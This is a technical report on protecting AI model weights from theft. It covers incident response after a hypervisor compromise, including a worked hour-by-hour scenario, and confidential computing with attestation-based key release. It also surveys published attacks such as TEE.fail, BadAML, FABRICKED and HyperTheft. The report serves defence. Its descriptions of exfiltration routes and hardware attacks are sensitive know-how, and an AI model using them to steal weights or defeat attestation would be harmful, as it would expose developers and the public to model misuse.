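The most detailed official instructions come from the SolarWinds case of 2020, in which intruders hid a backdoor in updates to Orion, a widely used network-management product. CISA's emergency directive *ED 21-01* required federal agencies to treat every host that Orion monitored as compromised, rebuild those hosts from trusted sources and reset every credential that the software used or stored. Such a broad assumption is even more justified for a hypervisor's management server, because it has full control of its hosts. If that server is compromised, every guest, snapshot, backup and key on those hosts counts as exposed, even if the guests' own logs show no sign of intrusion.

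Before anything is rebuilt, investigators should copy the logs, disks and snapshots, and also the memory of running machines, which a restart would wipe. Rebuilding erases traces that may be a model developer's only way to find out whether its weights were stolen. Security Magazine reports that CISA told agencies with signs of further intrusion to keep the affected systems disconnected and analyse them first.

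CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* requires organisations to investigate before they evict the intruder, and then to follow its steps in order. They disconnect from the internet and reset the key that signs Active Directory's login tickets. They reset it twice because the directory also accepts tickets signed with the previous key. They then remove known malware, reload the firmware of network devices, rebuild machines and replace passwords. They reconnect only after checking all of this.

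CISA expected this process to take a network offline for three to five days, according to HealthITSecurity. CISA official Jermaine Roebuck told MeriTalk that organisations have struggled with "the correct sequencing of actions". To help them, CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025) introduced a free tool that builds an eviction plan from a database of countermeasures. CISA wrote the SolarWinds guidance for Windows office networks, so a developer has to adapt it to a GPU cluster in advance.

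Rebuilding a host is slower than cleaning it but safer, because an intruder with full rights could have altered any file, including the tools that check for alterations. The CISA guidance lets organisations keep a machine if the intruder accessed its data but left no sign of changing it. This exception should not apply to a hypervisor host, because the intruder could have removed the signs. The developer should download the installation files for the rebuild on a clean computer and check their signatures. It should not restore a management server from a backup made during the intrusion.

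Reinstalling the hypervisor does not replace the hardware's firmware. CISA recommends comparing network devices' firmware with the vendor's fingerprints and, if possible, loading a known good copy. The developer should do the same for the servers' main boards, baseboard management controllers, network cards and GPUs. A compromised controller can return false information about its own firmware, so replacing the part is sometimes easier than proving it is clean.

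The developer can block a stolen credential at once, but should issue the replacement only when the machines that create and receive it are clean. For the example cluster, a safe order would be:

1. The identity provider's signing keys and the administrators' accounts, because whoever has those keys can log in as anyone.
2. The rebuilt management server's certificates and token-signing keys, and the rebuilt hosts' passwords.
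3. The key management system's access rules and master keys.
4. The key that encrypts the weights, followed by fresh encryption of the stored file.
5. The credentials of service accounts, suppliers and ordinary users.

In the reverse order, an intruder who still had the signing keys could log in and steal the new passwords.

### When to presume that the weights are gone

A developer cannot revoke stolen weights as it could a stolen password. Re-encrypting the stored file does not affect a copy the thief has already decrypted, and retraining only gives the developer a different model.

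Investigators may never be able to prove whether the weights were copied, so the developer should decide in advance when to presume that they were. It could presume so if the intruder was able to read the weights or get both the encrypted file and its key, unless records outside the intruder's control account for all the data that left. This rule will produce some false alarms, which cost money and damage the developer's reputation. Wrongly concluding that the weights are safe is worse, because governments and others who might face misuse of the model would not know to prepare. Developers will be tempted to require more proof, since they can easily keep an unproven theft quiet.

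### An unexplained snapshot, hour by hour

Suppose the developer runs its own hypervisor on the example cluster, which has 40 serving machines and two spares, and forbids snapshots of serving guests. At 9:00 a.m. on Tuesday, the morning inventory finds a 60 GB snapshot of a serving guest, created at 2:10 a.m. that day.

The engineer on duty leaves the file where it is and phones the head of security, because an intruder might be reading the company's email and chat. The storage system recorded the new file, but vCenter has no matching event. By 9:45 both people who can approve snapshots have said they did not approve this one. The missing event makes a colleague's mistake unlikely, though possible.

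At 10:00 the developer has to choose between watching quietly and cutting the intruder off. CISA's guidance puts investigation first, which makes sense because an intruder who notices the defenders may switch to a backdoor they haven't found. But any weights stolen during the investigation can't be recovered. The developer therefore blocks all outgoing traffic from the management and storage networks at a separate firewall. Users can still reach the model through a connection with an egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave.

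By 11:00 the team has worked out that the snapshot includes the credential the guest uses to request the decryption key. The snapshot does not include GPU memory, and at 60 GB it is far too small to hold the one-terabyte model. The developer blocks the credential and sets the key system to refuse all requests. The 40 servers keep running because their weights are already loaded, but any server that stops can't start again.

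The investigators spend the next three hours copying the snapshot, the logs and the memory of the management server. At 14:00 they find that a startup file on that server no longer matches its clean fingerprint. The management server controls all 42 hosts, so the developer now has to treat every one as compromised, including the two spares. Users' conversations are exposed as well. The developer disconnects the whole cluster, which takes the service down, but leaves the machines on until the investigators have copied their memory.

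At 16:00 the team starts checking whether the intruder took the weights. The oldest trace of the intruder is five weeks old. In that time the key system handled 61 requests for the key, but the servers started only 60 times. The extra request came at 2:31 that morning, and the storage system's log shows that someone read the entire encrypted file soon afterwards. The records of the main internet link look normal. But the cluster has a second link of 10 gigabits per second, and the system that records its traffic was down from 1:00 to 4:00. That link could carry a terabyte (8,000 gigabits) in 800 seconds, or just over 13 minutes.

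Nobody has shown that the weights were copied out, but the developer can't account for the data on the second link. At 17:00 it presumes that the weights have been copied and reports the intrusion to CISA. Complete traffic records from both links would have made the decision harder. The intruder had controlled the hosts for weeks and could have read the weights from a host's main memory without requesting a key, so the developer would have needed reliable records for all five weeks to rule out a theft.

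The rebuilding starts at 20:00. The team keeps the original disks of the management server and the affected host as evidence and installs new ones. By 8:00 on Wednesday it has a new identity provider and management server, with new keys. It then rebuilds the hosts and reloads their firmware in batches of four, which take two hours each. The 42 hosts take 11 batches, or 22 hours, and the last hosts are ready at 6:00 on Thursday, 45 hours after the discovery. The developer waits until then to put any hosts back into service, though the first are ready on Wednesday, because an intruder on a host not yet rebuilt might break into them again.

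Before any server loads the weights, the team replaces the remaining keys. On Thursday morning, senior managers receive a list of finished work and remaining risks and decide whether to reconnect, as CISA recommends. The team then has 60 days under CISA's guidance to tighten control of the remaining administrator accounts.

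## Using confidential computing to keep weights from the hypervisor

In the example intrusion, the developer had to assume the weights had been stolen, partly because an intruder who controls a host can read them from its main memory without requesting a key. Confidential computing aims to remove that ability. The hypervisor still starts the guest, gives it memory and processor time, and can stop it at any time, but it can no longer read the guest's data. An intruder in the management plane could then shut the model down but not copy it from the servers that run it.

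Confidential computing protects the weights only at the boundary between guest and host. Someone who breaks into the guest, perhaps through a flaw in the software that serves the model, can read whatever that software can read.

### Keeping the host out of main memory

AMD's version for server processors is SEV-SNP, and Intel's is TDX. Both protect a whole virtual machine, so most existing software runs in it unchanged. A virtual machine protected this way is usually called a confidential virtual machine.

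The processor encrypts each confidential guest's data on the way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back, using a separate key for each guest that the hypervisor can't access. Encryption alone wouldn't stop the hypervisor from swapping two pieces of a guest's memory, or putting back an old copy of one, because the hypervisor fills in the guests' memory tables. The guest would then work with the wrong data, so both designs add access checks.

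AMD's processors keep a table of all the memory pages in the server, which records the guest that owns each page and the page's address in that guest's memory. The processor blocks the hypervisor from writing to a guest's private page or mapping it to a different address. The hypervisor may still be able to read the page, but it gets only encrypted data. Intel puts a small signed program, the TDX module, between the hypervisor and the guest. The module manages the private part of the guest's address table, and the hypervisor has to go through it to add or remove memory. Both designs also hide the guest's registers, which hold the values the processor is working on at that instant, whenever the hypervisor takes over.

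The developer now has to trust AMD or Intel, and the firmware they sign, instead of the hypervisor. Its software also has to encrypt anything secret before putting it in memory that the host can read. The guest needs this shared memory because network cards and virtual disks can't normally reach its private pages.

### Extending the protection to the GPU

A GPU can't reach private pages by default either. NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the usual solution, called a bounce buffer. The driver inside the guest encrypts the data and places it in shared memory. The GPU copies it from there and decrypts it internally. The driver and the GPU agree on a key when the driver loads. The encryption method, AES-GCM, also reveals any change to the data. Both sides count the messages, so the receiver rejects an old message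 that someone has recorded and resent.

In confidential mode, a firewall on the GPU blocks the host from accessing the protected part of the GPU's memory. The GPU also disables its debugging port and gives the server's baseboard management controller little more than basic health data. Without these restrictions, someone with remote control of the server's hardware could bypass the hypervisor and read a tenant's data.

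Two newer standards, TDISP and IDE, together let the GPU access private memory directly over an encrypted connection, which avoids the copying. Nertney and Mandakolathur present this as a future option for the B200. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a research system for running AI models in TEEs, reports that Nvidia did not yet support it.

Sources disagree about whether the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid write that they do, but Nvidia's documents don't support this for the B200s that Asad and Grunseid tested. On the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200), the weights sit unencrypted in memory chips that share a package with the GPU. The shared package makes the chips hard to tap, and the firewall keeps the host out. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that Blackwell, the B200's generation, encrypts data entering or leaving the GPU, but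 they don't describe encryption of this memory. They do mention keys that "encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories", which may have caused the confusion.

The clearest evidence is in release notes from the same month, where Nvidia (2025) states that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card whose memory chips are outside the GPU package, encrypts its traffic with those chips. The entry for the B200 contains no such statement, so the B200 probably shields the weights from access but does not encrypt them.

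| GPU | Weights in GPU memory | Link to the processor | Links between GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 (Hopper) | Shielded, not encrypted | Encrypted | Not encrypted |
| B200 (Blackwell) | Shielded; Nvidia does not claim encryption | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) | Encrypted | Encrypted | Not supported: one GPU per guest in the 2025 release |

None of these GPUs is designed to let the hypervisor read the weights. Encryption would help against someone who opens the server and probes the hardware. Nvidia says its confidential mode is not meant to stop sophisticated physical attacks, and researchers have since used one such attack, TEE.fail, to break TEEs on server processors.

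The example model needs all eight GPUs, so it also depends on the links between them. In August 2025 Nvidia's software supported only one B200 per confidential guest, so the model would not have fitted. A user later confirmed in the Nvidia forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* that eight B200s worked together with encrypted links under a newer driver. Asad and Grunseid's tests also used eight.

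### Releasing the key to the example cluster

Encrypted memory is of little use if the developer sends the key to the wrong machine. A dishonest host could start an ordinary virtual machine, call it confidential, and ask for the key. Attestation lets the developer check that the virtual machine is confidential before sending the key.

Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026), in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a NIST draft, work through the procedure for an encrypted AI model on an Intel TDX guest without a GPU. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, describes the matching steps for a GPU. Combined and applied to one server of the example cluster, they would look like this:

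1. The developer builds the guest's software, including the operating system, the GPU driver and the loading program, and records its fingerprints. It uploads the encrypted weights to the provider's storage and keeps the key in its own key system.
2. The hypervisor starts the guest. The hardware records the fingerprints of the software that loads, in a place the hypervisor can't alter. Each GPU resets, wipes its memory and starts in confidential mode with firmware that Nvidia has signed.
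3. The driver opens an encrypted session with each GPU. The guest creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private, and asks the developer's checking service for a challenge, a random number of at least 128 bits.
4. The guest collects nine signed reports, one from the processor and eight from the GPUs. Each includes the challenge, and the processor's report also includes the guest's public key. Every GPU has a secret identity key that Nvidia burned into the chip, and that key vouches for the one that signs the report.
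5. The checking service confirms that the signatures lead back to Intel and Nvidia, that neither company has revoked the certificates, that the challenge is the one it just issued, and that the fingerprints match. Nvidia publishes the expected values for each release of its driver and firmware.
6. A program called a key broker compares the result with the developer's release policy. If everything matches, it asks the key system for the key. The key system applies a separate policy of its own. The broker then encrypts the key so that only the guest's private key can open it, and sends it.
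7. The guest decrypts the weights in its private memory and sends 125 GB to each GPU over the encrypted sessions.

If the hypervisor swaps in a different loading program, the fingerprint changes, and if it replays old reports, they contain the wrong challenge. It can copy the broker's reply but can't decrypt it. It also can't pass off another GPU's report as genuine, because the guest fetches the reports over its own sessions with the GPUs.

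In the intrusion at the end of the previous section, the thief used a credential from a snapshot to request the key. The credential would not have been enough under this procedure, because the thief's machine could not have produced the right reports.

Attestation and encrypted copying add only a short delay. Schambach and colleagues measured an average of 1.16 seconds to attest a TDX guest with one H200, with the checking service on the same host. Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted copying to one B200 at about 10 GB per second. If eight GPUs loaded a terabyte of weights in parallel at that rate, each would copy its 125 GB share in 12.5 seconds. At 3.5 GB per second, another of their measurements, copying would take about 36 seconds, still much less than the 13 minutes needed to transfer a terabyte over a 10-gigabit link.

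### Who should check the reports

If the cloud provider runs both the checking service and the key system, an intruder in its management plane could make the checking service approve any machine, or make the key system release the key directly. The developer would then be trusting the provider again, through a more complicated system.

*$91,000 in Grants*, a blog page from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, summarises an analysis by Sweden's data protection authority of a plan to process video and sensor data from trucks in a TEE. The authority concluded that the cloud provider does not count as a controller of the personal data if the customer keeps control of both the attestation check and the encryption keys. The analysis concerns privacy law, but its reasoning also applies to model weights, because whoever decides which machines get the key controls the data.

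The developer should therefore run the checking service, the key broker and the key system on machines the cloud provider doesn't control, either its own or a second provider's. It will still depend on the chipmakers for certificates, revocation lists and expected values. In the example by Bartock and colleagues, Intel's own online service checks the reports from Intel's processor. This keeps the cloud provider out of the decision but adds some risk, since an online service is probably easier to break into than a processor. The developer can check reports on its own systems instead, but Nertney warns that local copies of the revocation data may be out of date.

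Anyone who can edit the release policy can obtain the key by adding the fingerprint of a malicious loading program, so every change should require approval from two people. The developer also needs at least two copies of the whole service in different places, because if the only copy fails, running servers will carry on but no new ones can start.

### What serving costs

GPUs calculate at practically the same speed in confidential mode. The slowdown comes from communication between the processors and the GPUs, and among the GPUs. Asad and Grunseid measured the slowdown by running each workload with confidential mode on and off, on one server with Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200 GPUs. They did not test whether the protection works.

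| Work | Model | B200s | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 1 | 34% to 39% |
| Serving, adapted software | Qwen2.5-72B | 1 | About 1%; 6.5% at worst |
| Serving, answers of 2,048 tokens | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | 4 | 1.5% |
| Serving, answers of 2,048 tokens | MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | 2.8% to 3.6% |
| Serving, answers of 256 tokens | MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | 14.4% |

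The large gap between the first two rows is mostly due to software. Normally, the serving program copies each new token back to the processor while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode, that copy makes the GPU wait. When Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker, they recovered nearly all of the lost speed. They report that the common serving programs did not yet include this change by default, so a developer who only switches on confidential mode could see the speed fall by a third and wrongly blame the hardware.

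Each command to the GPU also takes about 12 microseconds longer because it crosses an encrypted channel. In a test program that sent 181 commands for every step of text generation, a step took 2.4 times as long. When the program recorded all the commands in advance and sent them as one, a step took only 4% longer. Real serving programs can combine many of their commands this way, but usually not all of them.

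The losses in the three MiniMax-M2.7 rows occur because encryption slows the links between GPUs by roughly 10% to 18%. GPUs exchange much more data while the model reads a prompt than they do for each token of the answer, so the overall loss is smaller when answers are long. The loss also depends on how the developer divides the model among GPUs. When pairs of GPUs shared each attention calculation, a step in which the model relates the words of the text to one another, the loss grew from 9% to 14.5% as prompts got longer. In a test of another model, Qwen3.5-397B, each GPU did its own attention calculations, and the loss fell from 11% to 2%. The two tests used different models and numbers of GPUs, which may also have affected the results.

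Earlier measurements on Hopper vary just as much. *Confidential LLM Inference* found losses of 4% to 8% on an H100. Schambach and colleagues reported a throughput overhead of 35% to 63% on an H200 with Llama 3.1 8B, which was smaller when the GPU handled more requests at once. Their result looks like Asad and Grunseid's first row, a small model on software without the fix, though the hardware and software differ too much to be sure. Nvidia reports "minimal performance overheads" in its own tests on Blackwell with Qwen 3.5. Nvidia and Confidential.ai both sell confidential computing, but Asad and Grunseid also published their unflattering results and explained how to reproduce them, which makes the low overheads they reported more believable.

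In the example cluster, the developer would need to add 2 servers to its 40 to replace a loss of 3%, 7 to replace 14.4%, and 26 to replace 39%, at hundreds of thousands of dollars each. The closest test used MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, but the example model is more than four times as large, so the developer should measure the loss on its own model before ordering servers. Memory is not a problem, because confidential mode reserves only 0.7 GB of the 58 GB that the weights leave free on each GPU.

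### Training and work across several servers

Confidential computing slows training more than serving because GPUs exchange data constantly during training. On eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of 13% for a 41-billion-parameter model and 11% for a model of about 43 billion parameters that uses only part of its network for each token. When the first model was trained with 8-bit numbers, which normally make training faster, the slowdown was 24%. Their summary reports a range of 10% to 13% and omits the 24% result.

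Training a leading model takes far more than eight GPUs. Large runs use thousands, spread over many servers, and depend on GPUDirect RDMA, which lets network cards move data straight into and out of GPU memory. GPUDirect RDMA does not work in confidential mode, so the data has to go through each server's main memory and its encrypted buffers instead. Asad and Grunseid did not measure this detour, so their results are very little help in estimating the overhead of confidential mode in a large run. The same problem affects operators who use some servers to process prompts and others to generate answers.

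For now, a developer probably has to protect its largest training runs by other means, such as bare-metal servers and its own well-guarded management plane. These runs need as much protection as the serving cluster because the weights exist there first.

Larger protected units may ease the problem. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* page advertises the Vera Rubin NVL72, which extends the protected area over a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Many jobs that now need several servers would fit inside one rack, but training on thousands of GPUs would still require sending data between racks.

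### Mistakes that cancel the protection

SEV-SNP and TDX both have a debug setting that lets the host inspect a guest's memory. Nvidia's GPUs have a development mode, which is useful to engineers because the normal confidential mode disables the tools for measuring performance. The danger is that someone leaves it on. In normal mode, the GPU accepts no work until the attestation software or a user marks it as ready. In development mode, it is already marked as ready, so the model would load and answer questions as usual. Attestation would fail, but a developer who never checks the result would not find out.

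Even careful researchers skip security checks in test setups. Schambach and colleagues used a pre-production processor whose reports Intel's standard library couldn't verify, so they left out that step, and they ignored GPU measurements that their checking software didn't recognise. In their demonstration, Bartock and colleagues turned off the check on the key broker's certificate and kept passwords in a plain text file, which they tell readers to delete on a real system. Both teams disclose these shortcuts, which are fine in a test, but example configurations tend to end up in production.

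Old firmware is harder to spot because its signature is still valid, so the release policy has to set minimum versions and raise them after each security fix. But the provider decides when to update its hosts, and a developer that raises the minimum on the day a fix comes out may be unable to restart any of its servers. The developer should agree on update deadlines with the provider beforehand.

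Weights can also leave the protected area through storage. The host controls the guest's virtual disk, so if the loading program saves a decrypted copy of the weights there to speed up the next start, the hypervisor can read it. Swap files, crash dumps, training checkpoints and logs that record a key are just as exposed. The developer should turn off swap and crash dumps, and encrypt everything else the guest writes with a key that only an attested guest can get.

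Finally, Schambach and colleagues point out that someone who runs a Kubernetes cluster can open a command line with full rights inside a confidential virtual machine. If the provider operates Kubernetes for the developer, an intruder in the provider's management plane could do the same. To protect against such access, ENCLAVEX releases keys to one approved program instead of the whole guest and disables memory dumps. The additional check takes about 15 milliseconds. A server that only runs a model could also refuse all remote commands. That refusal should be built into the software whose fingerprint the developer checks, so that nobody can reverse it unnoticed.

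A developer can test for most of these mistakes before it uploads real weights. It can start a server in each debug mode, then with outdated firmware, then with an altered loading program, and confirm each time that the server doesn't receive the key. It can also put a recognisable string into a dummy set of weights and search the disks and logs for it from the host.

### What is in use and what is only proposed

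The hardware is on sale, and cloud companies including Microsoft and Google have rented out confidential virtual machines with H100s. Microsoft has also moved its own token signing, payment processing and licensing keys into TEEs, according to the Confidential Computing Consortium. Intruders abused its token signing in 2023 with a stolen key. These workloads involve small, valuable secrets rather than the weights of a leading model.

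Pattern Labs and Anthropic's 2025 guide is the best-known design for keeping weights from the hypervisor with confidential computing. Users' questions arrive encrypted, and only the trusted execution environment (TEE) can decrypt them. The developer's weights also stay encrypted until attestation shows that the TEE is running the expected program. The guide treats the build system for the protected software as a target too, because an attacker who tampers with it can make a malicious program the expected one, and that program would then pass attestation. The guide describes a design and isn't evidence that Anthropic serves Claude this way.

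ENCLAVEX is a research prototype. Bartock and colleagues describe a demonstration system that uses sample health data, and their report was still a draft when NIST's comment period ended in July 2026.

Some proposals go further. According to the Confidential Computing Consortium's summary of a 2026 conference, Microsoft's Mark Russinovich described a future stage in which customers would have cryptographic control over all data that leaves the cloud, even if the provider itself is compromised. Apple's Ivan Krstić argued that an attacker should have to compromise an entire fleet of servers to reach a particular user. That is a good goal for users' privacy, but it does not protect weights, because every server in the example cluster holds a complete copy.

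Jason Clinton of Anthropic suggested at the same event that confidential computing could let AI companies give trusted outsiders access to models with strong cyber-defence skills without leaking the models. If those outsiders ran the models on their own premises, they would have physical access to the servers, and the security of the weights would depend on physical protection that Nvidia does not promise.

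## Where confidential computing fails

Confidential computing works fairly well against an intruder who controls only the hypervisor. It is much weaker if the server's firmware also has a flaw, or if someone who can open the server helps the intruder.

### Control of the hypervisor alone

On some processors the hypervisor can still see a guest's memory in encrypted form, and this can reveal more than one might expect. Server processors from AMD and Intel encrypt each value roughly like this:

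`encrypted value = E(value XOR mask) XOR mask`

E is the encryption function with its secret key, XOR combines two strings of bits, and the mask depends on the memory address. The same value at the same address therefore always encrypts to the same result. Mixing in a fresh number at every write would prevent this, but the processor would have to store all those numbers. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) attributes Intel's choice to memory size, because the newer method let SGX, Intel's older TEE for single programs, encrypt up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB.

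Someone who can watch encrypted memory can tell when a program writes the same value twice, a leak known as a ciphertext side channel. *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu et al., 2024) used it against neural networks protected by AMD's SEV. It trained a second network to turn the pattern of repeated values into weights for a substitute model that does the same job, but it did not recover the original weights. The attacker had to know only the type of input, such as chest X-rays, and the type of task. The attack generated more than 8,000 sets of weights, and the substitutes scored between 77% and 97% on test data.

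This would be hard to repeat on a large language model. For a task with more than two possible answers, HyperTheft builds a separate yes-or-no model for each answer, and a language model usually chooses each token from tens of thousands of possibilities. HyperTheft also relies on the model doing its arithmetic in main memory. In the example cluster, the GPUs do the arithmetic, and the hypervisor can't read their memory in any form. Keys are a more realistic target. Yuan and colleagues note that the same kind of leak can reveal a private key in full.

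*DNN Latency Sequencing* (Park, Kong and colleagues, 2026) says that a microcode patch can mitigate the leak behind HyperTheft. AMD's Zen 5 server processors also introduced ciphertext hiding, which prevents the hypervisor from reading even a guest's encrypted memory. The encryption still produces repeated values, so an attacker who can tap the memory hardware can still exploit the leak. A developer that uses AMD hosts should ask for Zen 5 processors and confirm that the provider has enabled ciphertext hiding.

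Other researchers have attacked models inside SGX. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes a way to recover weights from the pattern of a program's memory accesses. It improves on an older technique that needs about 100 queries per parameter, or 100 trillion for the example model. Park and colleagues recovered a model's architecture, but not its weights, by timing its execution. They were right 94% to 97% of the time, depending on the software library, and needed no physical access. RAND points out that a model's architecture is hard to keep secret anyway. SGX protects programs on the main processor, so neither result shows that the hypervisor can read weights on a GPU.

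BadAML, a 2025 attack, is more worrying because it gives the host direct access to a guest's private memory. The host supplies each guest with tables that describe its virtual hardware, and the guest's operating system runs code in these tables. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, explains that a malicious host could use this code to read and change that memory. Edgeless Systems, a confidential computing company, reproduced the attack on SEV-SNP.

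The developer has to do most of the repair, by making the attestation check cover these tables as well as the guest's software. Intel's standard startup firmware for TDX guests can record the tables' fingerprints, but the Ritual engineer reports that Google publishes no signed values to compare them with. It would also help if the guest operating system blocked this code from accessing private memory.

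### A flaw in the firmware

AMD's server processors contain a small security processor that sets up SEV-SNP and produces attestation reports. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed that an attacker who controls the hypervisor and the motherboard's startup firmware could interfere with this setup. The researchers gained read and write access to a guest's private memory, switched on debug mode for a running guest, and forged attestation reports, all without SEV-SNP detecting it.

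The attack needs no physical access, and AMD's threat model treats both the hypervisor and the startup firmware as untrusted, so AMD could not dismiss it as out of scope. The researchers reported the flaw in August 2025, and AMD acknowledged it and planned to assign it CVE-2025-54510. Cloud administrators can often install startup firmware remotely, so an intruder in the management plane might be able to as well. A developer should ask whether its provider's hosts have a fix before sending them any keys.

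Schlüter and colleagues also wanted to study Intel's equivalent check but gave up because Intel does not document it. The lack of a similar result for Intel is therefore only weak evidence that TDX is safer.

In February 2026, AMD published a bulletin that includes eleven flaws it had found itself and fixed with updates to the SEV-SNP firmware (AMD, 2026). One could let a privileged attacker write to the table that records which guest owns each memory page, which could expose the guest's data. Another could let an attacker downgrade the firmware and reintroduce old flaws. None of the eleven has a severity score above 6.9 out of 10.

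These flaws show why the developer's key release policy needs minimum firmware versions. The attestation report states the version, and AMD derives the signing key partly from it, so old firmware can't normally sign as though it were new. For three families of AMD processors, the February bulletin gives these values:

| Processors | SEV firmware | Security patch level | Mitigation bits to check | Firmware sent to server makers |
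|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 | 1.37.23 | 0x1B | None listed | July 3, 2025 |
| EPYC 9004 ("Genoa") | 1.37.31 | 0x1B | 0 | June 27, 2025 |
| EPYC 9005 | 1.37.41 | 0x4 | 1, 2, 4 and 5 | June 30, 2025 |

A mitigation bit is a yes-or-no entry that shows whether a particular fix is active. Some of the flaws also need new microcode or an operating system update.

Checking the firmware version can fail to show whether a processor has been patched. AMD's August 2026 bulletin, *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, describes a flaw that could let an attacker with physical access run code on the security processor. AMD fixed the flaw even though it considers it outside its threat model. On EPYC 7003 processors, the update did not change the boot loader's version number, so the developer has to check bit 5 of the attestation report's platform information instead.

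AMD sent firmware fixes for the eleven flaws to server makers at least seven months before it published the bulletin. A developer that waits for bulletins before raising its minimum firmware versions could release keys to vulnerable hosts during those months. The developer can shorten the gap by asking the provider to report each firmware update when it arrives.

Raising the minimum does not affect servers that already hold the weights. Attestation typically happens once, at startup, according to NVIDIA, and the example servers may run for months. Thiergart and colleagues call for continuous attestation with logs that reveal tampering. A simpler version would check every running server once a day and restart any that no longer meet the policy.

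### Physical access

Firmware updates can't fix the memory encryption built into the chip. In September and October 2025, two groups of researchers published three attacks on this encryption, all of which require physical access to a server.

WireTap extracted a signing key from an Intel processor and used it to forge reports that Intel's own checking software accepted. Battering RAM redirected protected memory so that an attacker could read, alter or replay its contents. The Hacker News (2025) reports that it affects confidential computing on all systems with DDR4, an older type of memory. The WireTap team then extended its work to DDR5, the type that current servers use, in TEE.fail (Chuang et al.). TEE.fail took attestation keys from Intel machines that had every available update, and signing keys from a guest on an AMD Zen 5 processor despite ciphertext hiding.

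| Attack | Products | Result | Cost of equipment | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Signing key stolen; reports forged | Under $1,000 | None in firmware |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Protected memory read and altered | Under €50 | None in firmware |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Intel attestation keys and an AMD guest's keys stolen; reports forged | Under $1,000 | None; AMD plans none |

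Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that an attacker must also control the host's operating system to carry out TEE.fail. An intruder in the management plane may already have that control. Schneier says the attack itself takes three minutes and the Ritual engineer says about 15, so it would fit easily into a repair visit.

Chipmakers can sometimes repair such flaws. BadRAM, an earlier attack by the same team, used equipment worth $10, according to SecurityWeek. KU Leuven says AMD and Intel issued software fixes in response. TEE.fail is harder to stop because it exploits the encryption method itself. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change this method on existing processors through microcode, so the weakness will probably last as long as the hardware does.

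### The chipmakers' reply

Intel's announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), issued the day the attack became public, maintains the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for offering no mitigation. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* notes that both companies had responded the same way to WireTap and Battering RAM.

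Nvidia's position is less clear. Nertney and Mandakolathur say its confidential mode aims to protect against "basic physical attacks", including devices that tap the connection to main memory. They exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" but don't explain how the two kinds differ. TEE.fail is cheap and taps that connection, so it seems to be an attack this mode is meant to cover. But Nvidia depends on Intel and AMD to protect main memory, and neither company promises to stop this attack.

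The chipmakers reasonably argue that their products are meant for data centres that control who gets near the servers. The large cloud companies do this well. The Ritual engineer describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical security at Google. An attacker would have to get equipment past all of that, attach it to a live server and retrieve it later, which is hard to do unnoticed. But many customers pay for confidential computing because they don't want to rely on the provider, and Chuang and colleagues point out that the chipmakers expect these customers to rely on the provider for physical security.

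If a state can recruit a technician who is allowed to open servers, it may not need to get past the guards. An OC4 group can easily afford the equipment.

A government could also compel a provider in its own country to help. The Ritual engineer cites US national security letters, which demand records and can forbid the provider to tell the customer, and says the government issued more than 11,000 in 2023. The example is rather strained, because a demand for records is not an order to tamper with a server. But governments have other legal powers, and some governments would not need a legal basis.

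A developer that plans for state-backed attackers therefore can't copy the chipmakers' threat model. It should require two people to be present whenever anyone opens a server, and withhold keys from that server until someone who wasn't involved in the repair has inspected it. A developer that rents its servers has to put these rules in the contract and rely on the provider to follow them.

### Why one stolen key matters elsewhere

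An attestation key stolen from one server can undermine trust in machines anywhere, including in a data centre whose own servers are well guarded. An ordinary attestation report shows that a genuine processor signed it, but not where the processor is or who owns it. An attacker with the key from one genuine processor can therefore sign a report that describes a fully protected guest, and present it from a machine with no protection. The key doesn't have to come from the victim's data centre, since a state could buy a server and take the key from that.

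The WireTap researchers used a forged report to join a test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its data private with SGX, and received the secret from which the network derives its keys. All of the network's nodes share a master key, so one bad node can expose it. The example cluster has the same weakness, because every server receives the key to the same weights. If the developer's key broker accepts any genuine Intel processor, it could send this key to an impostor.

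Chuang and colleagues recommend that the customer list the processors it knows to be in secure places and accept only those. For the example cluster, the list would cover 42 servers. A key stolen from any other machine would then be useless, so an attacker would have to tamper with one of the 42. A developer that owns its servers can record their identities on delivery. One that rents them must get the identities from the provider, or ask it to sign a statement that a given machine is in its data centre.

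According to the Ritual engineer's essay, which seems to date from the first half of 2026, Microsoft signs the reports from confidential virtual machines on Azure to show that the machines run there. Google had no equivalent for its ordinary confidential virtual machines, though it was reportedly working on one. Intel had designed a standard way for any operator to sign for the processors under its control, but had not yet released the tools, and AMD had announced nothing similar. Proof of Cloud, an industry project, sends people to check that particular machines are where their operators say they are, which is slow but doesn't depend on a provider's signature.

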